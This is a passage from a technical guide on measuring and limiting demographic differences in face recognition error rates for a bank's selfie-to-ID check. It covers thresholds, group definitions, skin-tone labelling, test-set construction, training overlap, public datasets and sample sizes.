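The same shift in scores causes a larger ratio between groups' FMRs at a stricter threshold, because a bell curve falls away proportionally faster further out. Raising the threshold to make the service safer therefore reduces everyone's FMR but widens the ratio between groups. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a shift of only about 0.06 standard deviations raises a group's rate by 25 per cent. Real scores do not follow a bell curve exactly, and relatives and twins add high scores to comparisons between different people, but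 the example shows how small a shift the 25 per cent rule allows.

Testers who fix the FMR instead of the threshold will miss the shift, and Grother has argued against the practice, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans for further biometrics bias evaluation unveiled in EAB webinar*. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel illustrate the problem with an invented system in which three groups had FNMRs of 0.1, 0.9 and 7.1 per cent at one shared threshold. Yet the groups' curves of FNMR against FMR overlapped, because this kind of plot in effect gives each group its own threshold.

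Testers can also compare the scores directly, without choosing a threshold. *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition* (2023) proposes three such measures, and ISO/IEC 19795-10 allows testers to report differences in average scores. Developers can use these measures to check whether the model itself treats groups differently. The measures are less useful in a contract, because the same half-step shift can mean three times as many false matches in one case and ten times as many in another.

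Suppose the bank wants to bring the affected group's FMR back to 1 in 10,000. It can raise the threshold by half a standard deviation, either for everybody or only for that group. The outcome depends on whether the group's mated scores are also half a standard deviation higher than everyone else's. In this example, mated scores have the same spread as non-mated ones, and the original threshold gives everyone else an FNMR of 1 per cent.

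| Threshold | Everyone else: FMR | Everyone else: FNMR | Affected group: FMR | Affected group: FNMR if only strangers' scores are higher | Affected group: FNMR if all its scores are higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, for everybody | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 6.4 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.24% |
| Raised for everybody | 0.12 in 10,000 | 3.4% | 1 in 10,000 | 3.4% | 1% |
| Raised for the affected group only | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 3.4% | 1% |

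Raising the threshold for everybody makes the service refuse more genuine people in every group. If the affected group is small, the bank would refuse about 48,000 more of its 2,000,000 genuine applicants a year. The higher threshold would also lower everyone else's FMR to about 1 in 80,000, eight times stricter than the bank needs.

### Separate thresholds

A separate threshold avoids that drawback. If all of a group's scores are higher, as the Florida Institute of Technology's results for African Americans suggest can happen, a separate threshold makes both error rates equal across groups. People outside the group are unaffected, and people inside it get the same protection against impostors as everyone else. Their FNMR rises, but it was unusually low only because the shared threshold was too low for their scores.

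If only the strangers' scores are higher, a separate threshold returns the group's FMR to normal, but its members are then refused more than three times as often as other people. The bank has to choose which kind of inequality to accept.

Separate thresholds also require the service to know each person's group. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel object that software would have to classify people first, which adds a step that can fail, and can fail more often for some groups. Anyone put in the wrong group would face the wrong threshold every time. If the software judged the group from the selfie, an impostor might change his appearance to get a lower threshold.

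A bank could avoid some of these problems, since an identity document usually gives its owner's date of birth and often their sex. The document would not give skin tone or ethnic origin, so the bank would have to ask for or guess this sensitive information about every applicant. People within any such group also vary, so one threshold for everyone born in Africa, for example, would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

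The other objection is moral. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel think that separate thresholds may be unethical because they treat people differently on purpose. ISO/IEC call this "differential treatment" and distinguish it from unequal results. With separate thresholds, two applicants with the same similarity score could get different answers because of their sex or origin, and the bank would have to explain that to the one it refused. A defender can reply that the same score is weaker evidence of identity in a group where comparisons between different people also produce high scores, so a single threshold already treats the groups unequally. This is a serious argument, and it is strongest where the bank reliably knows an applicant's group and all of that group's scores are higher.

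A service that follows NIST's rules must use one fixed threshold, so it cannot set a different threshold for each group. To make performance more equal, it has to find an algorithm whose scores differ less between groups.

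## Choosing the groups a target must cover

An equal-performance rule protects only the groups it names. An algorithm that often confuses older West African women with one another can still pass a test that only compares women with men. ISO/IEC 19795-10 leaves the choice of groups to the tester. A bank can start with the groups its service will be used on, then add groups for which other tests have found performance gaps, and finally groups that the law protects.

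### Drawing up the list

Temoshok and colleagues' rules for opening accounts require services to assess demographic effects in conditions close to real use. They define the user base by the expected users and their devices, so a bank's list of groups covers phones as well as people. Census figures for the areas the bank serves are a better source than its customer records, because people whom the old process turned away never became customers. A shop with face recognition cameras has to count everyone who walks past them.

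The next groups to include are those with known gaps in accuracy, even if those groups are small. For example, NIST's results give a bank in Warsaw good reason to name women born in West Africa in its target, even if few of them apply.

The law also protects groups that error tests rarely cover. Britain's Equality Act protects nine characteristics, including disability, religion and gender reassignment. Marriage, also on the list, is unlikely to affect a face comparison, but the others could. ISO/IEC mention strokes, cleft lips and eye surgery as possible causes of differences in performance, but give no specific method for testing them. A headscarf hides part of the head, and a person who has changed gender may have an old photograph on their passport. These groups are usually too small or too varied to measure a reliable error rate. The bank can still ask a few dozen volunteers from these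 groups to try the service, which would reveal outright failures. It can also offer another way to open an account.

### Labels for origin, sex and age

Self-reported race fits the terms of discrimination law better than any physical measurement. However, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* that its categories change over time and differ between countries. Broad categories also hide differences. NIST does not use "Asia" as a single group because it would combine people who look very different, and some algorithms do well on East Asian faces and badly on South Asian ones.

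NIST uses country of birth as a stand-in for ethnicity. Passports usually list it, so nobody has to judge ethnicity by appearance. But it is a poor guide to ethnicity in countries with a lot of recent immigration, such as France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Countries with little immigration can also be diverse, such as Nigeria, which has Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller peoples. A British bank would learn little from country of birth, because most of its Black and Asian customers may have been born in Britain, so it should ask people for their ethnicity.

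Under the ISO/IEC standard, testers can determine a person's sex by self-report or a DNA test, and must state which they used. They can separately record gender, which the standard treats as a social category. In NIST's gallery, about 0.2 per cent of people had photographs with conflicting sex records, because of typing errors or changes in the sex they reported. Conflicts this rare barely affect a comparison between women and men.

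Age is the most reliable label, since documents give a date of birth, but the choice of bands matters. The FIDO Alliance puts everyone over 50 in one band, although some of the highest false match rates in NIST's tests were for women over 65. The FIDO Alliance also excludes people under 18 from its tests, so a bank that offers accounts to teenagers has to add a band for them.

ISO/IEC advise against guessing any group label from the face picture under test. A distorting lens, for example, could change both the guessed group and the similarity score and create a false link between them. Testers should instead collect the labels when they take the pictures.

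### Reading skin tone

The Fitzpatrick scale is the oldest skin scale in common use. It sorts people into six types by how easily they burn and tan, so it measures sensitivity to the sun rather than skin colour. Dermatologists introduced it in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet treatment for white patients, and added two types for darker skin in 1988. *Gender Shades* and many later studies had raters assign Fitzpatrick types from photographs, which is not how doctors use the scale.

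In a study for the Department of Homeland Security, Howard and colleagues tested the Fitzpatrick scale on 345 volunteers, 181 Black and 164 white. They measured each person's skin with a colormeter, a hand-held device that presses against the cheek and supplies its own light, and the volunteers chose their own Fitzpatrick type from a standard list. Fitzpatrick type accounted for 48 per cent of the variation in measured lightness, while self-reported race accounted for 72 per cent. Within each racial group, Fitzpatrick type was only weakly related to measured lightness.

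The same study tested whether software can read skin tone from photographs. Lightness runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white). Across different pictures of one person, the readings varied by 38 or 39 points on average, three times the 13-point gap between the averages of the two racial groups. All these pictures came from one room with standard office lighting, so pictures from the web could be even less consistent. Readings improved when the researchers controlled the photography:

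| Photographs | Correlation with the colormeter |
|---|---|
| Various cameras, various days | 0.45 |
| Same day, with each camera's average lightness corrected | 0.78 |
| One camera, corrected using a plain grey background | 0.92 |

Many automated methods convert such readings into an angle:

individual typology angle = arctan((L − 50) / b) × 180 / π

The individual typology angle classifies skin tone from L, the lightness, and b, the position between blue and yellow. If b is 15, a face with a lightness of 60 gets an angle of 34 degrees, which counts as "intermediate" skin. If a darker exposure lowers the lightness reading to 45, the angle drops to −18 degrees and the same face counts as "brown". The formula also leaves out the balance between red and green.

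Poor readings of skin lightness can lead a bank to blame race for differences in scores that lightness caused, and to retrain its model when it needs better lighting. Howard and colleagues simulated similarity scores that depended on sex, age and skin lightness but not on race, and then ran a standard statistical analysis 1,000 times. With the colormeter's readings, the analysis wrongly identified race as a cause in 16.5 per cent of runs. With readings from the least controlled photographs, it identified race in 99.6 per cent of runs and lightness, a real cause, in only 29.2 per cent.

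People can rate photographs instead, now usually on the Monk scale, which shows ten colours from light to dark. Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, had three annotators use it on 1,000 people, with a ten-page protocol and reference pictures. On average, two annotators chose the same tone 38.8 per cent of the time and were within one step 88 per cent of the time. This agreement is good enough to separate very light from very dark skin, but the disagreements cause errors at the edges of bands. If testers grouped tones 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 10, and people were spread evenly over the ten tones, one-step disagreements alone would lead two annotators to put about one person in ten into different bands.

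More training does not stop raters from disagreeing about skin tone. In *Analysis of Manual and Automated Skin Tone Assignments for Face Recognition Applications* (2021), Krishnapriya, King and Bowyer found that raters using the Fitzpatrick scale still disagreed when they had example pictures and colour-corrected images. Experts may also be judging different things. In *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* (2023), photographers tended to rate the skin in the picture, while some dermatologists tried to estimate the person's skin tone without sun exposure.

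The race of the person being rated also affects skin tone ratings. Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, showed photographs of eight people to about 1,500 volunteers. The volunteers rated Black people about two steps darker on the Monk scale than white people with the same measured skin lightness. Asian, Black, Hispanic and white raters all showed this effect, so a larger or more diverse panel would not average it out. Eight faces are too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but it is much larger than the effect of the rater's own race.

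Self-ratings have a smaller bias of the same kind. When Cook and colleagues had about 1,750 people rate their own skin, white people chose tones just over one step lighter than people of other races with equally light skin. Showing the scale on a white background instead of a grey one moved the Monk ratings by 0.7 steps. The researchers proposed a new ten-colour scale, based on 2,517 colormeter readings, that matched measured skin colour better than the Monk scale, especially for lighter skin, but the racial bias remained.

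A bank that recruits volunteers in person should measure their skin tone with a colormeter, because the readings do not depend on a rater's judgement. Make-up does affect the readings, and they differ slightly between the two sides of one face. Where volunteers take part from home, self-rating on a grey background is a reasonable substitute.

Grouping by skin tone can't replace grouping by origin, because the two seem to matter for different errors. The department's 2019 test of eleven systems linked darker skin to lower mated scores, which lead to false non-matches. Howard and colleagues cite another study in which African Americans had more false matches than white people, and skin tone did not explain the difference. This evidence is weak because the study estimated skin tone from the photographs, but it fits NIST's finding that false matches vary with region of birth even in good portraits.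 The bank should group people by skin tone when it measures false non-matches and failures to acquire, and by origin when it measures false matches.

### Combining attributes

A service can meet its limit for women and its limit for people with darker skin, yet fail women with darker skin. In this invented example, the bank allows an FNMR of 1 per cent and tests four groups of equal size:

| FNMR | Lighter skin | Darker skin | All |
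|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Women | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.95% |
| All | 0.5% | 0.95% | 0.73% |

Every total is below 1 per cent, but women with darker skin have a rate of 1.4 per cent. With more attributes, the totals can hide higher rates. Two sexes, three age bands and three skin-tone bands make 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combined groups, or cells. If the cells are equal in size, each makes up a sixth of its age band, a sixth of its skin-tone band and a ninth of its sex. One cell could then have an FNMR of 6 per cent while all eight single-attribute groups stayed within 1 per cent.

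Splitting the 18 cells by two capture conditions, such as a bright room and a dim one, makes 36. Some gaps may appear in only one condition, such as lower accuracy for dark skin in poor light. The number of volunteers need not double, since each person can take a picture in both rooms. Adding an attribute of the person requires more volunteers. Splitting the 18 cells by four regions of origin, for example, would make 72, and each volunteer would belong to only one of them.

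With so many cells, some will hold too few people to support a verdict, and the number needed depends on the error rate that the bank wants to check. The bank could use this rule:

| Group | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Each sex, age band, skin-tone band and region of origin on its own | Its own limit |
| A cell with at least 2 per cent of expected users | Its own limit |
| A smaller cell where earlier tests found at least twice the overall error rate | Its own limit |
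| Any other cell | The bank reports the rate, with the number of people and errors |

The figures of 2 per cent and twice the overall rate are judgements. A bank could defend other figures, as long as it sets them before it sees any results. If the bank struggles to recruit people for a cell that has a limit, it should keep recruiting rather than move the cell to the last row. If a cell in the last row shows a rate above the limit, the bank should test more people from that cell before it releases the service.

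### FIDO's quotas

The FIDO Alliance sets shares for the people who take part in its tests, and allows minor deviations with its approval:

| Attribute | Group | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Under 18 | 0% |
| Age | 18–30, 31–50, and 51 or over | 25–40% each |
| Gender | Male and female | 40–60% each |
| Gender | Other | 0–20% |
| Skin tone | Monk 1–3, 4–6 and 7–10 | 25–40% each |

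These quotas work well for one attribute at a time, but the alliance sets none for combinations. In a test of 245 people, each age band and skin-tone band must have at least 62. All 62 people in the darkest band could be men, and the test would still meet every requirement in the table. Spreading the 245 people evenly over the 18 combinations would put only 13 or 14 in each.

The bias that Cook and colleagues found in self-ratings is large enough to put a white person and a Black person with equally light skin into different bands in the alliance's optional test of differences between groups. A buyer can use the results for each band as a rough check, but should not read much into a small difference between neighbouring bands.

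### Whether to collect this information at all

Some people object that recording race or skin tone is intrusive. A list of customers by ethnicity could leak, or a later owner could use it to discriminate. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of data, which companies may not process without a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent. Age and sex are not in that category. Skin tone is not named either, but it can reveal ethnic origin, so a careful company would treat it as special category data too.

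This is a strong objection to labelling every customer, but the bank needs labels only for the people in its test. A service with one fixed threshold does not need applicants' group labels. For the test, the bank can pay volunteers who know what it will record and why. In the first study by Cook and colleagues, only 8 of 1,857 volunteers declined to have their skin measured. These people had already agreed to take part in biometric research, so the general public might refuse more often.

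Testing volunteers does not show how the service treats real applicants after release. The bank could ask a sample of applicants to give their ethnicity voluntarily, and keep the answers from the staff who decide on accounts. People who answer may differ from those who refuse, so the bank would still need the volunteer test.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, offers providers of high-risk systems another legal ground for processing special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends.

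The exception would not have helped the bank, because the Act does not class systems that only confirm a claimed identity as high-risk. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems. The EU Council gave final approval to a package of changes to the Act in June 2026 (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". A bank should check the amended wording before it relies on the exception, but it does not need the exception for its test if its volunteers have given explicit consent.

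## Building a test set that can enforce the target

The bank now has a list of groups and a limit for each one. To enforce the limits, it needs pictures of people from every group. A badly built collection can hide a gap between groups or show one that does not exist.

### Keep the supplier's training people out

The test should include only people whose pictures the supplier never used for training. Holding back some pictures of each person in the training data is not enough. A model learns in training to tell those particular people apart, so it will also do this better on their other pictures than on pictures of the bank's customers, nearly all of whom will be new to it.

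Many public tests break this rule. *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) found that 47 per cent of the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a long-standing test set of web photographs, also appear in a popular training set. The overlap raised measured accuracy by about one percentage point at most, with larger increases on harder tests.

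One point sounds harmless, but the effect is far larger at strict thresholds. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, trained a model on pictures of about 2 million people and tested it on 93,431 people from another collection. They then removed everyone who seemed to be in both collections, along with duplicate entries, which left about 10,100 people. For each version of the test they set the threshold to give the FMR in the first column:

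| FMR | FNMR, everyone | FNMR, only people new to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.46% | 1.65% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.71% | 4.49% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38% | 19.14% |

Part of the rise comes from the threshold. A tester sets the threshold for a strict FMR from the highest scores among non-mated pairs. Training pushes apart the people it covers, so their highest non-mated scores are lower than those of new people. At an FMR of 1 in a million, the threshold was 0.34 when the test included everyone and 0.53 when it included only new people. A bank that adopted the lower threshold would accept strangers more often than the supplier's test indicated.

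Random samples of about 10,100 people from the full test gave the same low error rates as the full test, so the smaller number of people did not cause the rise in errors. The samples do not rule out that people missing from the training collection had worse photographs, which could account for some of the rise.

Overlap also distorts comparisons between suppliers. At an FMR of 1 in a million, a second model had 3.2 times the first model's FNMR on the full test, but only 1.5 times on the new people. Overlap could distort comparisons between groups in the same way. If a supplier trained on many famous Europeans and few famous Africans, a test on celebrities would overstate its accuracy for Europeans.

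A tester with access to the training data can look for people who appear in both the training and test sets. Dai and colleagues used a separate model to compare each test person with everyone in the training data, and recorded the best match score. To learn how high that score can be by chance, they did the same for 4,000 of the training people, leaving out each person's own entry. They flagged any test person who scored higher than 99.9 per cent of those 4,000. The method flagged 14 per cent of the people in IJB-C, another standard test set, although the makers of the training collection had reported removing them. Visual checks suggested that about 10 per cent were in both.

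An independent laboratory should run this check, because a supplier that received the test pictures could train on them. Photographing new people is simpler. In the same study, 60 and 49 per cent of the people were flagged in two test sets collected from lists of Chinese celebrities on the web, compared with between 0 and 0.3 per cent in three sets whose makers had photographed the people themselves.

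### Collect pictures as the service will

The bank's service compares a selfie with the portrait on an identity document, so the test should do the same. Volunteers should use their own phones and documents. The FIDO Alliance requires separate tests for a photograph of the document and for the digital portrait on its chip, because the two differ in quality. For photographed documents, the laboratory must recruit people with a variety of document types, such as passports and driving licences.

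The age of the portrait matters too. Grother and colleagues describe a study by Cook and colleagues in which the gaps between groups were different when pictures were taken up to four years apart rather than on the same day. With the longer interval, women had lower mated scores than men. A laboratory that photographs each volunteer twice in one afternoon would miss this. The bank should record when each document was issued and check that no group has much older portraits than another.

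### Give every group the same conditions

Suppose lighting is the only thing that affects a service's FNMR, which is 0.5 per cent in a bright room and 3 per cent in a dim one, whoever is in the picture. The bank recruits its lighter-skinned volunteers mostly at its head office and its darker-skinned volunteers mostly at a badly lit branch:

| Volunteers | Pictures in a bright room | Pictures in a dim room | Measured FNMR |
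|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 80% | 20% | 1.0% |
| Darker skin | 20% | 80% | 2.5% |

The test shows an FNMR two and a half times as high for darker-skinned volunteers as for lighter-skinned ones, although the service has the same FNMR for both groups in the same light. The bank can avoid this misleading result by having every volunteer take a picture in both rooms. If darker-skinned volunteers still have a higher FNMR in the dim room, the bank knows that the service handles dark skin badly in poor light.

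Real datasets have this problem. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) tested software that finds people in pictures. It worked better for people with darker skin on their own dataset, but better for people with lighter skin on another public dataset. Poses, and how much of the body was visible, also affected the results. When they repeated the comparison for one program using only pictures that showed most of the body, they found no significant difference between skin tones.

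If people in one group tend to have older phones, they will get worse results, and a test that gives everyone the same phone will not show it. The bank therefore needs two figures for each group. The first is the result with the same phones and lighting for everyone, which shows whether the software performs differently across groups. The second is an estimate of how often the group's members will be refused in practice, which the bank can get by weighting the test results by how often the group uses each kind of phone and lighting.

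### Record what the service refuses

Volunteers whose pictures the service rejects must stay in the results. In NIST's tests, Grother and colleagues gave a score of zero to any comparison in which the software could not process one of the pictures. This raises the FNMR, as it should, but it also lowers the FMR, because a rejected picture can never match a stranger's.

Suppose a group's FMR is 1.5 in 10,000 when the service accepts both pictures, and the limit is 1.25 in 10,000. If the service refuses a fifth of the group's selfies and the tester gives those comparisons a score of zero, the measured FMR drops to 1.2 in 10,000 and the service passes. The tester should therefore calculate the FMR only from comparisons that the service scored, and report each group's refusal rate separately.

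A fraudster who already has an account could deliberately send a selfie so bad that the service refuses it and the search for duplicate accounts finds nothing. Grother and colleagues recommend investigating refused pictures as though the search had raised an alarm. The test should count them as alarms too, since each one would give the bank's staff a case to review.

### Seal the set

Once the supplier has the test pictures, it can adjust its software to them, and the test no longer predicts how the service will treat new people. For software that runs on ordinary phones, the FIDO Alliance has the supplier deliver its product as a self-contained package, which the laboratory runs under its own control. The supplier may not receive or keep the pictures.

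A supplier can also gradually fit its software to the test without having any of the pictures, if it learns after each test which groups its software failed on and returns with a new version every month. The bank can give suppliers a smaller practice set of different people and use the sealed set only for release decisions. After several releases, it should replace some of the volunteers.

The bank cannot freeze the set completely, because volunteers may withdraw their consent. Xiang and colleagues promise to replace, where possible, the pictures of people who withdraw from their dataset. The bank should recruit a few extra volunteers for each group and keep a record of every change.

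### Balanced and representative sets

A balanced set has the same number of people in each group, which makes it good for finding gaps. A representative set has the same mix of people as the service's users, which makes it good for predicting totals. Suppose the bank has three groups of applicants and can afford 3,000 volunteers:

| Group | Share of applicants | True FNMR | People in a balanced set | People in a representative set |
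|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.5% | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| B | 8% | 1.0% | 1,000 | 240 |
| C | 2% | 3.0% | 1,000 | 60 |

The representative set contains only 60 people from group C. With one comparison per person, there is about a one-in-six chance that none of them would fail, and group C would then appear to get the best service when it actually gets the worst. The balanced set would produce about 30 failures in group C, which is enough to expose the problem. But its overall failure rate would be about 1.5 per cent (45 in 3,000), much higher than the rate among the bank's real applicants.

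The bank can calculate the real total from the balanced set by weighting each group's rate by its share of applicants:

overall FNMR = (share of A × FNMR of A) + (share of B × FNMR of B) + …

Here the total is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 1.0 + 0.02 × 3.0 = 0.59 per cent. If the mix of applicants changes, the bank can update the total without new pictures. With 82 per cent of applicants from A, 8 per cent from B and 10 per cent from C, it would be 0.79 per cent.

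Whether a service passes NIST's 25 per cent rule can depend on which total is used. Group B's rate of 1.0 per cent passes easily against the balanced total of 1.5 per cent, but fails against the weighted total of 0.59 per cent, which sets the limit at 0.74 per cent. The weighted total is the right one to use because the rule refers to the population that the service serves.

Weighting makes the total sensitive to chance failures in Group A, which carries 90 per cent of the weight but has only 1,000 people in the balanced set. Two more failures among them would raise the total from 0.59 to 0.77 per cent. The bank should therefore recruit a fixed minimum number of people from every group, then add more from the largest.

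### Which strangers to compare

For false matches, the tester also has to choose which strangers to compare. Suppose the bank has two groups of equal size. The FMR is 2 in 10,000 between strangers from the same group and zero between strangers from different groups. If the tester pairs people at random, the result is:

| Pairs | Share of random pairs | FMR |
|---|---|---|
| Both people from group 1 | 25% | 2 in 10,000 |
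| Both people from group 2 | 25% | 2 in 10,000 |
| One person from each group | 50% | 0 |
| All pairs | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

Each group's rate is twice the overall rate, so both groups break the 25 per cent rule, although the service treats them alike. With 18 equal groups, each group's rate would be 18 times the overall rate. The overall rate is low only because it includes easy cross-group comparisons that the group rates leave out. If the tester calculates the overall rate from same-group pairs too, it is 2 in 10,000, and both groups pass the rule. The contract therefore has to require the same kind of pairs for the group rates and the overall rate.

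For any number of groups, the rate over random pairs is

overall FMR = sum over all groups i and j of (share of i × share of j × FMR between i and j)

The false match rate over same-group pairs is a weighted average like the one for the FNMR. It can be far higher than the rate over random pairs, because similar people are falsely matched more often.

NIST measured the effect with 883,356 portraits of 696,288 people, which gave about 195 billion non-mated comparisons. Its *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother et al., 2019) describes eight ways of pairing the portraits, from anyone with anyone to people of the same sex, age group and country of birth. With the report's example algorithm, the closest pairing raised the FMR more than tenfold within every country. Howard, Sirotin and Vemury's 2019 test of another algorithm produced the hundredfold rise mentioned earlier.

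Random pairing probably came from fingerprint testing, according to Grother and colleagues. Developers thought that genes had no clear influence on the fine details of a fingerprint, so it made little difference which strangers a tester compared. But people of the same sex and origin share many facial features.

The bank should apply its FMR limit of 1 in 10,000 to pairs of the same sex, age band and region of origin. A supplier could object that this exaggerates the danger because most strangers are not alike, but an impostor with several stolen documents can choose the one whose owner looks most like him. Meeting the limit on these pairs requires a higher threshold than meeting it on random pairs, so the service will refuse more genuine applicants. The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade sponsors tests that fall between these two approaches, pairing only people of the same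 sex.

Searches need a different test design. The mix of people in the gallery affects who gets false alarms, so the tester should build a gallery with the same mix as the bank's customers and search it for people who are not in it.

Mistakes in the identity labels can badly distort measurements at the strictest thresholds. If one person is in the set under two names, a correct match between the two entries counts as a false match with a very high score. Dai and colleagues found the same photograph under two names in one collection. At an FMR of 1 in 10 million, duplicates like this pushed the threshold so high that the FNMR was 72 per cent, and merging them cut it to 3.6 per cent. Volunteers who sign up twice to be paid twice would cause the same error. The bank should check identity documents at recruitment, ask volunteers whether they have relatives in the test, and report results for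 pairs of relatives separately.

### What public datasets can and cannot do

Public datasets are cheaper than recruiting volunteers. These are the main ones that offer some balance between groups, or avoid overlap with training data:

| Dataset | People | Pictures | Where the faces come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racial Faces in the Wild | About 12,000 | About 40,000 | Celebrity photographs from the web |
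| Balanced Faces in the Wild | 800 | 20,000 | Celebrity photographs from the web |
| Casual Conversations, version 1 | 3,011 | 45,186 videos | Volunteers |
| Casual Conversations, version 2 | 5,567 | 26,467 videos | Volunteers |
| FHIBE | 1,981 | 10,318 | Paid volunteers |
| DigiFace-1M | 99,999 | About 500,000 | Computer-generated |

Racial Faces in the Wild has about 3,000 people in each of four groups, which it calls African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. Its pictures come from MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft withdrew in 2019 but which survives in edited versions used for training. Dai and colleagues flagged 89 per cent of the people in one of those versions as also appearing in a newer training set, so a model trained on either will probably have learned many of the faces in the test. Its makers also relied partly on software to assign the group labels. The standard test has only 3,000 non-mated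 pairs per group, so a service with an FMR of 1 in 10,000 would usually produce no false matches in a given group.

Balanced Faces in the Wild splits the same kind of broad ethnic categories by sex, with 100 people in each of eight groups. That gives 4,950 pairs of people per group, which is again too few to test the bank's limit. Its pictures come from VGGFace2, another collection that developers use for training.

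Meta made the two Casual Conversations datasets with people who agreed to take part. Xiang and colleagues compared them with 25 other datasets and noted that the people in version 2 mostly sit indoors and face the camera. All the videos in version 1 come from North America. In version 2, half come from Asia and Oceania and 42.5 per cent from Latin America, but none come from Africa or Europe. A bank in Warsaw or Lagos would learn little about its customers from either dataset.

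Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Xiang and colleagues built, is the best documented of these sets. It covers 81 countries and areas, and the people pictured reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. It includes everyday pictures from 785 camera models. Companies may test commercial products on it but not train face recognition on it. Three older open-source models were less accurate on it for people who use "she", and Xiang and colleagues traced this to greater variety in their hairstyles.

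*Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) also lists faults in FHIBE. Sony asked its recruiters for roughly equal numbers in 50 combinations of age, pronouns and ancestry, but young people and people of African and Asian ancestry are over-represented, while older people and people with lighter skin are under-represented. All the participants are adults who passed an English test. Some people may appear under two identity numbers, so Hutiri and Hoag advise testers to leave out pictures that show two people. Xiang and colleagues divided the set by age, pronouns, detailed ancestry and skin tone together, and got 1,234 groups with a median of nine pictures each.

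Computer-generated faces avoid both overlap and consent problems because the people do not exist, but models may perform differently on them than on real faces. At an FMR of 1 in a million, Dai and colleagues measured FNMRs of 19 and 29 per cent for two models on real people the models had not seen. On DigiFace-1M, a set of generated faces, the same models had almost identical rates of 34.2 and 34.5 per cent, so a buyer who relied on that set would have missed the difference between them.

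The newest option is a method for making test sets. Dai and colleagues started with a collection of about 2 million people, removed everyone in the known training data of two public models, and sampled 150,000 of those who remained. The resulting test set is large enough to measure extremely rare false matches, but the guarantee of no overlap with training data covers only those two models. Its pictures were collected from the web without the consent of the people in them.

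These sets can help the bank screen out weak suppliers, but none of them pairs a selfie with an identity document, so the bank still needs its own volunteers. To build FHIBE, Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and kept 10,318 of them, or about $30 per picture kept. Quality checks, legal work and a data platform cost roughly another $450,000. The bank needs far fewer labels per picture than Sony did, so its pictures should cost less. The total will depend mainly on how many people it has to recruit.

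## How many people a test needs

The number of volunteers the bank needs depends on what it wants the test to prove and how much doubt it will accept. Even a test with no errors leaves some doubt. If a service wrongly refuses 5 per cent of older women, about 8 in every 100 tests with 50 older women would still show no errors.

### What a test without errors proves

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)^n. The rule of three gives the rate at which that chance drops to 5 per cent:

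p ≈ 3 / n

After 300 comparisons without an error, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the true error rate is at most 3/300, or 1 per cent. To show an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 comparisons without an error. If the bank accepts 80 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 1.61 and it needs only about 16,100. But a service whose true rate is exactly at the limit then has a one-in-five chance of passing, instead of one in twenty.

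The FIDO Alliance sized its tests with these rules. Its 245 people form 29,890 pairs, and 3 / 29,890 is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. Its smallest test has 25 people. If the product rejects none of them, the 80 per cent rule gives 1.61 / 25, or 6.4 per cent, which is just under the 7 per cent limit. At 95 per cent confidence, the same result shows only that the rate is below about 11 per cent.

A test that allows no errors can also fail good products. A service with a true FNMR of 0.5 per cent, half the bank's limit, would complete 300 comparisons without an error only 22 per cent of the time. A test of 3,000 comparisons can allow up to 20 errors and still show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. The same service would pass this larger test 92 per cent of the time.

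*Biometric Testing Best Practices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) adds a rule of 30 for estimating an error rate. Once a test has produced 30 errors, the tester can be 90 per cent confident that the true rate is within 30 per cent of the measured one. For an FNMR of 1 per cent, that takes about 3,000 comparisons. NIST (2015) warns testers not to read the rule as an instruction to continue until the thirtieth error, because then they would not know the size of the test in advance.

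### Counting people instead of comparisons

All these rules assume that the comparisons are independent. Comparisons that share a person are not independent, because whatever causes one to fail often affects the others too. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* therefore warns that ten comparisons from each of 100 people give less certainty than one from each of 1,000.

Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, give a formula for the loss. If each person makes m attempts, the variance of the measured FNMR is larger than it would be with independent attempts by a factor of

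1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between one person's attempts. It is 0 if a failure gives no information about the same person's next attempt, and 1 if all of a person's attempts end the same way. With ten attempts per person and ρ = 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so 1,000 comparisons from 100 people give about as much information as 357 independent ones.

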